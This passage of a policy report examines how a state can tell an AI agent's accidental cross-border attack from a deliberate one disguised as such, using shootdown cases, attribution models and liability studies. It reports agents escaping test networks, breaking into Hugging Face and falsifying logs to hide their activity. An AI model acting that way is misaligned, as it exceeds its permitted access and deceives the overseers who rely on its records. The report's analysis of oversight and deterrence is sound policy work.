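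After the Iranian shootdown, Canada started the Safer Skies Initiative, which promotes coordination between armed forces and civil aviation. More than 200 people attended its fourth forum in 2025, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Statement by Prime Minister Carney on the National Day of Remembrance* (2026). The best evidence of changed practice comes from early 2026. According to WAM's *ICAO Council recognises Iranian attacks as unlawful acts* (2026), Gulf states and Jordan closed airspace and rerouted flights while under Iranian missile and drone attack. They had strong reasons to do so whatever ICAO advised. The EU's aviation safety agency also warned airlines in January 2025 to avoid western Russia.

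Courts have penalised one careless decision of this kind directly. Castanet's *Victims' families mark six-year anniversary of Flight PS752 downing in Iran* (2026) reported that in 2025 Ontario's highest court upheld a ruling that Ukraine International Airlines must pay full compensation to the families of passengers on flight 752. The airline had failed to prove that it was not negligent in letting the flight leave Tehran. The airline did not shoot down the aircraft, but could have kept it on the ground. Of the penalties in these cases, this one is closest to the week's delay in the port case, because it falls on a company that chose not to wait.

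ICAO also plans to change who investigates shootdowns. The country where a crash happens normally leads the inquiry, which let Iran investigate its own armed forces. An amendment on conflicts of interest in these investigations will bind states from November 2028, according to Radio Farda's *پیگیری خانواده‌های جان‌باختگان پرواز ۷۵۲ به اصلاح مقررات هوایی بین‌المللی انجامید*. The families of the Flight 752 victims campaigned for it for six and a half years.

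### What six famous cases leave out

These six cases are among the best-known shootdowns, and governments may treat famous ones differently. They involved mass deaths, wreckage and grieving relatives whose governments backed them. An air-defence crew that tracked an airliner, nearly fired and then held back would normally leave no public record, so the cases don't show how often caution prevented a shootdown. The cases are also not independent, because Soviet or Russian forces, or separatists whom Russia armed, were responsible for three of them, and Iran and Ukraine each shot down an airliner and lost one.

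Six shootdowns in 41 years are also too few to show whether states became more careful. If the average stayed at six per 41 years, chance alone would produce three or fewer in about 15% of such periods. The long American record without another such shootdown since 1988 is even harder to interpret, because one ship's mistake is not enough to estimate how often such mistakes would otherwise have happened.

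In every airliner case a person launched the missile, under the command of a state or, with MH17, using a launcher that a state had supplied, whereas nobody in the port case ordered the break-in. On the Vincennes, software helped mislead the crew, but Rogers gave the order to fire and wrote to his superiors the next day that he alone was responsible. Even the MH17 rulings rest on a closer link than the one between country A and its company's agent, because Russia had armed the separatists and backed them in a war, while A's government had merely allowed a private company to operate.

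## Claims that the AI acted on its own as cover for a deliberate attack

In the port case, country B has only country A's word that no ministry ordered the break-in. Suppose a ministry did order it. Officials wanted the port closed for a week, so they asked the company to leave the route open and give the agent a task that would lead it there. B would see the same stopped cranes and hear the same apology from A's ambassador as if the agent had acted on its own. Unlike Russia, which denies any part in the destruction of MH17, A would admit that the attack came from its territory and deny only that anyone intended it.

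If B excuses accidents, attackers will claim that their attacks were accidents. But if B punishes accidents as heavily as attacks, a government whose company really lost control of an agent gains nothing by reporting the accident or handing over logs.

B could instead charge less for accidents and reject some of the claims. Suppose that closing the port is worth $5 billion to A, and that B's penalty is $3 billion for an accident and $20 billion for an attack. If B accepts every claim, the attack earns A $2 billion. If B rejects a false claim with probability q, A expects to pay 3 + 17q billion dollars, and the attack becomes unprofitable once q passes about 12%. With no charge for accidents, q would have to pass 25%. So a fixed charge for accidents also makes lying less attractive. But B will sometimes reject a true claim, and an innocent A then pays $20 billion.

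### Opening the records

Suppose B initially puts the chance that A ordered the attack at 20%. A's claim of an accident should leave that figure unchanged, because guilty governments make the same claim. B then asks to see the company's records. Suppose 80% of innocent governments and 10% of guilty ones would open them.

In 100 such cases, 80 governments are innocent. Of these, 64 open their records and 16 refuse. Of the 20 guilty governments, 2 open their records and 18 refuse. Only 2 of the 66 governments that open their records are guilty, so opening them lowers B's suspicion to 3%. Refusing raises it to 53%, since 18 of the 34 governments that refuse are guilty.

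The result depends on B's initial suspicion and on how easily a guilty government can produce convincing false records. The last column assumes that half of guilty governments can.

| Suspicion at the start | After refusal | After openness | After openness, if half of guilty governments can fake records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 0.7% | 3% |
| 20% | 53% | 3% | 14% |
| 50% | 82% | 11% | 38% |

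Refusal is poor proof of guilt, even if 53% of the governments that refuse are guilty. An innocent government may refuse because the records describe unpatched software flaws or a secret military project. If B treated every refusal as proof of an attack, it would punish 18 of the 20 guilty governments and 16 of the 80 innocent ones.

But B could avoid having to reach a verdict by charging $3 billion for a crossing with open records and adding a surcharge for closed ones. A guilty government refuses to open its records 90% of the time, so a surcharge of about $2.2 billion is enough to make the $5 billion attack unprofitable. If half of guilty governments can fake their records, the surcharge has to exceed $4 billion. An innocent government with secrets worth more than the surcharge would pay it and not be called an aggressor.

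### Khan and Khashoggi

Long before governments could blame software, they blamed people for acting alone. In October 2003, a ship bound for Libya was found carrying parts for uranium centrifuges. Investigators traced them to Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had built up Pakistan's enrichment programme. On 4 February 2004 he confessed on Pakistani television to passing on nuclear technology and said the government had never authorised it. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan confined Khan to his house for five years and did not let American or UN inspectors question him in person.

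The United States accepted the story, at least in public. A week after the confession, President George W. Bush described a network run by Khan and his associates, and repeated Musharraf's assurance that Pakistan would never again be a source of proliferation. In March, Washington announced that it would make Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, a status that eases arms sales. The United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The head of the UN's nuclear agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, doubted that Khan had worked alone. In 2008 Khan withdrew his confession and said that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea, which Pakistan denied. Khan and Musharraf each had an obvious interest in the version he gave. When the United States imposed sanctions over the network in January 2009, it named Khan, 12 other people and three companies, but not the Pakistani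 state.

Saudi Arabia had less success in blaming a killing on agents who had acted without authority. The journalist Jamal Khashoggi entered its consulate in Istanbul on 2 October 2018 and never came out. Saudi officials said at first that he had left, then that he had died in a fist fight, and then that people exceeding their authority had killed him in a rogue operation. Donald Trump had already suggested "rogue killers" after a telephone call with King Salman. Egypt, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates praised the king's handling of the affair.

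Few others believed it. Turkey had recordings from inside the consulate, and its investigators had waited 13 days to enter the building. The US Senate unanimously held Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman responsible. American intelligence agencies later concluded that he had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi, partly because he controlled the security services so completely that officials were very unlikely to have acted without him. Trump wrote that the crown prince might or might not have known, and that the United States would remain a steadfast partner, citing Saudi arms purchases, oil and Iran. Washington again sanctioned individuals, 17 in all, but not the crown prince.

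In both cases, the American government's response seems to have depended more on what it needed from the accused state than on the evidence. Stronger evidence made the Saudi story harder to believe but changed the penalty very little. An attacker whose cooperation B needs may therefore not need a convincing lie, and an innocent government with few allies might face sanctions even if it tells the truth.

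The intelligence agencies' argument from control would also be weaker against a government that blamed an AI agent. Companies repeatedly and publicly lost control of their agents in 2026, so a government's control over its security services no longer shows that it ordered what an agent did. Investigators can question a suspected official and a court can jail him, but a ministry can delete the model it blames.

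### When better detection weakens deterrence

Investing in better detection may not resolve B's dilemma. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that better detection sometimes makes attacks more frequent.

The model has one defender and several possible attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to attack at a time. The defender sees an imperfect signal, so it can miss an attack, perceive one that never happened, or blame the wrong attacker. It gains by retaliating against the guilty party and loses by retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough. Each attacker knows this and weighs its private gain from attacking against the added risk of retaliation.

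When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and the others less, so the others attack more too. Russian military intelligence seems to have relied on this when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses.

In one example, Iran is the defender and retaliates only when it is at least 75% sure who attacked. Israel and Saudi Arabia each have an opportunity to attack a third of the time. Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and correctly identifies the rest. It misses a third of Saudi attacks, mistakes a third for Israeli ones and correctly identifies a third. Israel then attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. An attack that looks Israeli is Israeli 76% of the time, just enough for Iran to retaliate.

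If Iran now improves its monitoring and detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi, it can no longer be 75% sure that an attack that looks Saudi came from Saudi Arabia. It therefore stops retaliating after those attacks, and Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. More of the attacks that look Israeli are then Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating after those too, and Israel also attacks whenever it can. The chance of an attack in any period rises from 43% to 67% because the additional detections make Iran less sure who attacked.

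Very good evidence can also backfire. Suppose the United States, which retaliates only when at least 50% sure, learns to recognise code that only North Korean hackers use, but the code appears in only a quarter of their attacks. When an attack from North Korean servers lacks that code, the United States will be less sure that North Korea is responsible, and so less willing to retaliate. By the model's formulas, North Korea's chance of attacking rises from 25% to 33%. An innocent government's logs could also change how B interprets a crossing without them, but here the missing evidence would increase suspicion, because B would expect to see logs.

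Baliga and colleagues model doubt about who attacked rather than whether the attack was intended, but accidents can be treated as one more suspect. If B suffers two deliberate attacks and eight accidents in a period and can't tell them apart, each has a 20% chance of being deliberate. If companies take more care and halve the accidents, the chance rises to 33%, and falsely claiming that an attack was an accident becomes riskier. Careless companies therefore give cover to attackers, including those in other countries. If new monitoring instead detected 16 more stray agents but no more attacks, the chance would fall from 20% to 8%.

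In 1998, American investigators mistakenly blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks that three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel had carried out. In 2016, a supposed lone hacker called Guccifer 2.0 claimed to have stolen the Democratic Party's files, but American officials later concluded that Russian agencies had invented him.

In the model, a defender does better if it commits to its responses in advance, though it should sometimes promise to retaliate less after the most ambiguous attacks. The model also assumes that a defender sure of the culprit would want to retaliate. American conduct towards Pakistan and Saudi Arabia suggests that this assumption often fails, and better evidence can't fix that.

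### Whether people excuse a machine

Governments also have to explain their response to voters, who may judge a machine's mistake differently from a person's. Psychologists have tested this mostly with workplace and traffic accidents. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) describes an experiment in which 164 people read about accidents involving a worker and a robot. When the description said the worker was operating the robot, participants usually blamed the worker. They tended to blame the robot only if they believed it was autonomous. In experiments on cars driven jointly by a person and a computer, people blamed whichever had made the only error, but they blamed the computer less when both had erred.

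A guilty government would welcome the first result, because calling the agent autonomous shifts blame away from the people around it. The second result would help that government less, because in the port case both the agent and an engineer had made mistakes.

Military experiments focus mainly on operators. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) varied the degree of machine autonomy and measured how much a representative sample of Americans blamed drone operators for a mistake that killed civilians. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham) used three studies with 628 people to examine how blame divides when a person and a machine both act independently. Neither paper includes a foreign government that uses the machine as an excuse. Both also measure blame rather than willingness to punish, and people might blame an agent while still wanting its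 country punished.

In Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments on attitudes to nuclear launches, which are closer to this case, automation made an accidental launch seem more likely to the British public but not to members of parliament. The excuse that "the AI did it" might therefore sway voters more than the ministers who decide on sanctions.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to plan for such claims. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), their presidents backed an emergency channel for AI in 2023. At the first talks, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. The release of Anthropic's Mythos model revived the idea of a channel in 2026.

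On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI). The Chinese government confirmed a channel for "AI incidents" a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Each describes the channel in a single sentence, whereas the 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow listed what the two sides had to report.

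An investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an incident means a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts disagree about the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources to be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The port closure would meet both thresholds, but the Hugging Face break-in would clearly meet only Triolo's. A rule that excluded the break-in would have excluded most of the known incidents of 2026. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report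 serious incidents.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US-China AI channel should let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 2 and 3 November, the two militaries discussed how to avoid misunderstandings, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But on 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree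 on human control of military SI*.

Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, looks to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model. Washington and Moscow agreed to set them up in 1987, and they still operate round the clock. She thinks the model would help the United States and China if they avoided its limitations. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two countries to get used to talking before they need to.

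Even a working hotline would not solve B's problem. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considers the hotline a step in the right direction. But if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered the attack could also call to deny it. According to American and Chinese experts in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, interference with a nuclear command network could leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

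### Evidence an innocent state could offer

A prompt warning helps most if it arrives before the victim has found the source. Suppose 30% of innocent governments give such a warning, and 3% of guilty ones do so as a trick. If the victim initially sees a 20% chance that the government is guilty, a warning lowers that to about 2%, while silence raises it only to 26%. Silence is only weak evidence of guilt because an innocent government may not know about the crossing, as A's government did not in the port case.

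Logs can show who gave the agent its task, what the task was and how the agent left its test network. Wijk and colleagues could establish why the agents attacked Hugging Face because they had the agents' written reasoning. But an interested party holds the logs and could change them, and others may be able to as well. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents in that attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company could guard against later changes by sending an outside body a short code computed from each log as it is written, since any edit to the log would change the code. A matching code would show that nobody edited the log afterwards, but not that the log was complete or accurate to begin with.

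B's own records are harder for A to tamper with. Hugging Face's records, for instance, showed that the intruders had left almost all customer data alone, which looks more like the behavior of a stray agent than of a spy. A careful attacker could imitate this, but only by giving up some of what it wanted.

Investigators could also rerun the test if A gave them a copy of the model and its original instructions. If the model broke out of a simulated network in, say, 3 of 10 attempts, A's claim of an accident would be plausible. If it never broke out in 200 attempts, B would have reason to ask what else the agent had been told. A ministry could have trained the model to break out of networks, so investigators would also want the training records.

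All of this requires access, which governments give reluctantly. OpenAI restricted what Wijk and colleagues could examine, even though it had invited them. A foreign government could expect less access, particularly to a military laboratory. The test records for port software would also show B's hackers how to attack A's ports. Inspectors from a third country could read the records and report only whether the records support A's account, as long as both sides trusted the inspectors.

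B could make honest claims easier by publishing in advance which records it will ask for and how much each would reduce the penalty. Companies in A would then have a reason to keep those records from the first day of a test, since it is too late to start after a crossing.

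## Studies of whether liability for negligence makes organisations more careful

Country B's offer of a lighter penalty for good records works only if companies in A change their habits to avoid a penalty they may never face. The model of carelessness depends on the same assumption. Researchers have tested it in hospitals, factories, mines and paper mills, where accidents are common enough to count. The effects they found are mostly modest and depend on how likely the penalty is and who ultimately pays it.

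### Patients who cannot sue

Medicine has the most studies, because American states keep changing their malpractice rules. The cleanest comparison is in *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019), which used an American military rule that barred active-duty service members from suing over treatment by military doctors on a base. Their families and military retirees could sue over care in the same hospitals, and all three groups could sue over care in civilian hospitals under contract to the military.

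Frakes and Gruber measured the difference between on-base and off-base care for active-duty patients, then subtracted the same difference for families and retirees. This removes ordinary differences between military and civilian hospitals. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue. Their records cover nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013.

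Patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care, measured by spending, and 22% less diagnostic testing, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these patients died or returned to hospital more often. The threat of a lawsuit led doctors to provide more care without visible benefit to patients. An AI developer might respond to a penalty in the same way, by running more tests and writing more reports that look good afterwards but prevent little.

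The results may not apply to other patients. Service members are healthier than most people, so poor care may do them less visible harm, and military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried.

### Caps on damages

Many US states cap what a patient can receive for pain and suffering, which lowers the penalty for carelessness without removing it. Zabinski and Black's *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* used hospital billing records to compare avoidable injuries in Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which adopted such caps between 2003 and 2005, with those in states that had none. According to the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom's Jotwell review of an early draft, these injuries rose by 10% to 15% relative to 26 comparison states. The rise was gradual, and deaths did not visibly increase. The version published in 2022 also links caps to more preventable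 injuries, according to AHRQ's *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022).

Billing records miss many injuries. All five states acted within three years of each other, and Zabinski and Black concede that some other change in those states' health care could be the cause.

The broader literature gives less support to deterrence. Mello, Frakes, Blumenkranz and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. The table gives their counts, and some studies appear in more than one row.

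| What the studies measured | Studies | No association with liability | Some evidence of an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

### Why the medical studies disagree

Part of the explanation is that malpractice law poses a very weak threat. Engstrom notes that only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and that one in six valid claims receives no payment. The chance that a negligent injury leads to a payment is therefore about one in 60, compared with one in two in the worked example. Insurance covers most of the cost, and a doctor's premium seldom depends on that doctor's own record. Under Shavell's correction for poor detection, damages would have to be about 60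 times the harm to restore the incentive. A cap on damages weakens this threat only slightly, so a study that finds caps have no effect provides little evidence about what a strong threat would do.

A study's findings also depend on which outcome it measures and for how long. A study that measured only deaths, or only the first year or two after a cap on damages, would have missed the injuries that Zabinski and Black found.

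Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published alongside the review, point out that cause and effect are hard to separate because careless hospitals attract more claims. Of the 37 studies, 21 measured liability at least partly by the number or cost of claims or by insurance premiums. Even if the fear of lawsuits made every hospital safer, the hospitals with the most lawsuits could still be the most dangerous. The effect of liability on care and the effect of care on claims could then cancel out in the data.

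Studies can also be too imprecise to detect an effect that exists. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) discuss this problem at length in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, a review of more than 100 pieces of evidence. They still conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduce medical spending without generally harming patients, with Zabinski and Black's result among the exceptions. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from caps, supported their research, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

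The military study and the study of caps may be compatible. Frakes and Gruber compared patients who were often in the same hospitals. If the fear of lawsuits had led a hospital to count its surgical instruments or clean its wards better, patients who couldn't sue would also have benefited, and the comparison would have missed the improvement. Zabinski and Black compared whole states, so their method could detect a slow decline in a hospital's routines. Routines matter more for AI developers, because an engineer who leaves a route open is usually following the company's habits.

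Raising the required standard of care may do more than raising damages. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe a 2016 study by Frakes and Jena of states that made the standard for malpractice more demanding. Preventable complications in childbirth fell in areas where care had been poor, and didn't detectably change where it had been good. Many of these states had replaced local custom with a national standard for judging doctors. A rule based on custom would similarly give the British AI Security Institute no reason to improve the test settings it defends as common practice.

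### Inspections with and without fines

Evidence from workplaces is stronger, because regulators sometimes choose whom to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% in the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 2% to 16% and 8% to 40%. There was no detectable loss of sales or employment.

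The inspections were random, but the comparison group was not, because the researchers did not know the full list from which inspectors had drawn and had to find comparable firms themselves. For this reason the Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the causal evidence as moderate, although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

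The same team then studied a true lottery, which the federal safety agency, OSHA, used between 2001 and 2010 to pick workplaces to inspect from 13,251 of the country's more dangerous ones. The chosen workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. This probably understates the effect of an inspection, because about a fifth of the chosen workplaces never received one and inspectors visited about a quarter of those not chosen within three years anyway. In their 2023 analysis, Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400.

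These studies measure the effects of inspections and fines together. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012) tried to separate them using data from Pennsylvania factories. Injuries fell by 19% to 24% a year in the two years after an inspection that ended in a fine, but did not fall after an inspection without one. The fines themselves may not have caused the difference, because inspectors impose them where they find violations, and those factories had more to fix. Injuries also did not fall after fines at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

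A field experiment in India also suggests that visits alone do little. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator that doubled its inspections of randomly chosen factories, and compliance barely improved. The inspections that the regulator aimed at the plants it suspected most cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. Inspectors in country A would likewise need to know which laboratories run the riskiest tests.

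### Effects on companies that were not punished

Most of a fine's effect may be on firms other than the one fined. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution from large American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two thirds, and the other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. The mills seem to have learned that their regulator was serious. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. Shimshack and Ward (2008) found that even mills already within the law cut their pollution further when a regulator fined another mill.

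The mills reported their own discharges, so some of the apparent improvement could come from inaccurate reports. Regulators also don't choose at random when to impose fines, so violations may have fallen for some other reason, although it would be an odd coincidence if fines usually came just before such a fall.

Publicity about one workplace's penalty can also make other workplaces more careful. From 2009, OSHA issued press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a threshold, usually $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares the effects of penalties just above and just below the threshold. The two groups of penalised workplaces had behaved about equally badly, but only those above the threshold appeared in the local press. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations, and they also had fewer injuries.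 Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement. He thinks employers mainly feared that their own workers would demand higher pay or leave.

Since 2010, mining companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to include their safety violations in financial reports, although this information was already on a government website. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) found that citations and injuries at these companies' mines then fell by more than a tenth compared with other mines, but productivity fell too.

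Johnson's press releases reached the people whose opinion the employers cared about, whereas the non-monetary sanctions that Shimshack and Ward studied were mostly letters and orders that few people outside the industry read. This may explain why his result seems to conflict with their finding that only money mattered. Publicity might work well on the company in the port case if its staff were ashamed of what had happened, because an AI developer's engineers are scarce and can easily find other work. It might not if they saw the break-in as an impressive demonstration of their model.

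### Who pays the penalty

The law can change who bears the cost of an accident without changing the total. American courts often let an injured patient collect the full damages from any defendant, usually a hospital with more money than the doctor. Several states have limited this, so that each defendant pays closer to its own share. Courtemanche and Garuccio collected results for childbirth after such reforms. Six showed improvement, three showed no effect and none showed harm. The economists Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod suggest that doctors took more care once they could no longer rely on the hospital to pay.

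*Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) surveyed reviews of the evidence on medicine, cars, products, pollution, workplaces and company directors, and found clear support for deterrence only for directors. Insurance can weaken that deterrence. Companies that insured their directors against shareholder lawsuits were more likely to overpay for acquisitions and to have to correct their published accounts, though this may be partly because directors who intend to take risks buy more insurance.

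The evidence on drivers is mixed. When a state or country adopts no-fault insurance, victims claim from insurers and careless drivers no longer face lawsuits. Van Rooij and Brownlee cite six studies that found fatal accidents rose by 2% to 15%, and five that found no effect. Drivers already have a strong reason to avoid a fatal crash, so liability may add little deterrence.

Firms that can't pay damages are a larger problem. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) estimated that companies' attempts to escape liability for long-term hazards raised the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A large company could hand dangerous work to a small one with few assets to lose. Their evidence is indirect, because they counted firms, not accidents, and the number of small firms grows for many reasons.

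Newer studies measure the damage itself. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company responsible for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they spent less on pollution controls. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post a bond or buy insurance against environmental damage. About 6% of producers, mostly small ones with poor environmental records, left the market almost at once, and pollution incidents fell sharply.

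These results fit the judgment-proof problem well. If insurance were required, the start-up in the worked example, which no penalty could deter, would have to find an insurer or stop testing. But the Texas regulator and insurers had decades of data on leaking wells, and no insurer has comparable data on escaped AI agents.

### Likely penalties and heavy ones

In the model, a penalty of $12.5 billion makes up for a detection rate of one in ten. Van Rooij and Brownlee cite research on crime that casts doubt on this. Certainty of punishment matters more than severity, and some studies find that punishment deters only once its probability reaches 25% to 40%. If developers behave like the offenders in these studies, they might ignore the threat of a $12.5 billion penalty.

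Findings about individual criminals may not apply to organisations, because a company with lawyers and risk managers probably weighs rare losses more carefully than a burglar does. In a laboratory experiment by Eisenberg and Engel (2014), students who harmed other players in a game had to pay damages with some probability. Damages equal to the harm didn't keep the players cooperating, but tripling the damages did, as did making payment likely enough. Higher damages could therefore make up for a low probability of having to pay, at least at the stakes of a student experiment.

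Doctors also misjudge their risk of liability. Sage and Underhill write that doctors' beliefs about liability come largely from rumours and political campaigns, and that their fears respond little to changes in the law. A foreign government's sanctions schedule could likewise have little effect on engineers' fears, since they may never hear of it.

### Whether fear of penalties suppresses reports

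Many medical experts believe that malpractice suits lead doctors to hide mistakes. Sage and Underhill say that many doctors regard a claim as almost a criminal accusation, which makes them less open about errors. They add that lawsuits uncover facts, because a court can make a hospital hand over its records. Both effects are hard to measure because nobody knows how many medical errors there are.

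Aviation offers better evidence. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misread an ambiguous clearance, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines' pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System was set up afterwards and has collected more than two million reports. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, so the people who receive reports don't impose penalties, and they remove names before sharing anything. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

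The clearest measured change comes from Denmark, which in 2001 gave aviation staff immunity for mistakes they reported, kept the reports confidential and made it an offence not to report. Air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the law and about 980 in the first year under it. Most of the new reports concerned matters that nobody would have written up before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together are a fairer comparison, and they rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. If flying was no more dangerous that year, the threat of punishment had kept staff from reporting about two thirds of these serious cases.

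Denmark changed several things at once, including the reporting forms and the effort put into explaining them, so immunity may not account for all of the increase in reports. Nobody knows how many accidents the reports prevented. But the Danish law worked much like the model's discount for confession, combined with a penalty for silence.

Immunity can cover the person who reports without covering the company. Engineers at the company in the port case could report an open route without risking their jobs or licences, while the company remained liable for any crossing. This addresses part of what went wrong at OpenAI in early July, when news of the agents' messages did not reach the right people. It would not help if the company decided to stay silent.

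An outside auditor can report what a company would rather hide, but its independence depends on who pays it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment that instead assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sometimes checked their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

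### From factories to AI laboratories

The precautions in these studies were well known. A factory manager who fears a fine can install a guard on a machine, knowing that it prevents injuries. Some AI precautions are also well known. The company in the port case knew how to close the route, and whoever left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet could have checked the connection. For lapses of this kind, the workplace and pollution studies are reasonable evidence that inspections and fines would help.

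These studies are much weaker evidence about agents that find a flaw nobody knew of. A penalty can make OpenAI search harder for such flaws, but none of the studies measured what happens when the people under threat don't know what would work. Liability for medical errors may come closest, since many errors have no obvious remedy, and the studies of it have the least encouraging results.

The measured effects are also smaller than the one assumed in the worked example, where care lowers the yearly chance of a crossing from 10% to 2%. A 9% fall in crossings, like the fall in injuries after federal inspections, would lower that chance only to 9.1%. But the maximum federal fine for a serious workplace violation was $7,000 during the years of the lottery. An AI developer would face a far heavier penalty, so its response might be larger.

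Nobody could run a comparable study of serious crossings. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% yearly chance of one, and a penalty halves it. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need roughly 430 developer-years with the penalty and as many without, or about 86 years of data from all ten developers. Minor crossings could be studied quickly if a developer really has dozens a year, but the study would need honest reports, which a heavy penalty makes harder to get.

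Every penalty in these studies also came from an authority that could inspect the offender, compel evidence and collect the money. The paper mills reacted to their neighbour's fine because the same regulator could soon fine them too. Country B has no such powers over a company in A, so the nearest equivalent to these regulators is A's own government.

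## Laws and lawsuits that punish unsafe AI development

A government with authority over a developer can punish it for unsafe practices without waiting for a crossing. Police similarly arrest drunk drivers who have hit nobody. In the port case, country A could fine the company for testing an attack agent on a network with a route to the internet, whether or not the agent found the route.

A practice-based rule like this has two main advantages. The threat applies to a real decision, because somebody at the company chose to leave the route open, and an inspector could have found the route during the week before the break-in, while the port in country B was still working. The penalty can also be much smaller, $200 million instead of $2.5 billion in the worked example.

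### Disputed standards and closed doors

Punishing unsafe development requires deciding which practices are unsafe, and developers, governments and testers don't yet agree. AISI, the British government's testing institute, defended the settings of its July exercise as common practice. After Reuters revealed what OpenAI called the "wiki incident", the company wrote that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour by models during training, testing and use, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

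Even a clear rule can fail to cover the danger. A test network might pass every inspection and still contain a flaw that nobody knows about until an agent finds it, as happened at OpenAI in July. A company that fears inspectors may also spend its money on what they check, like the doctors who feared lawsuits.

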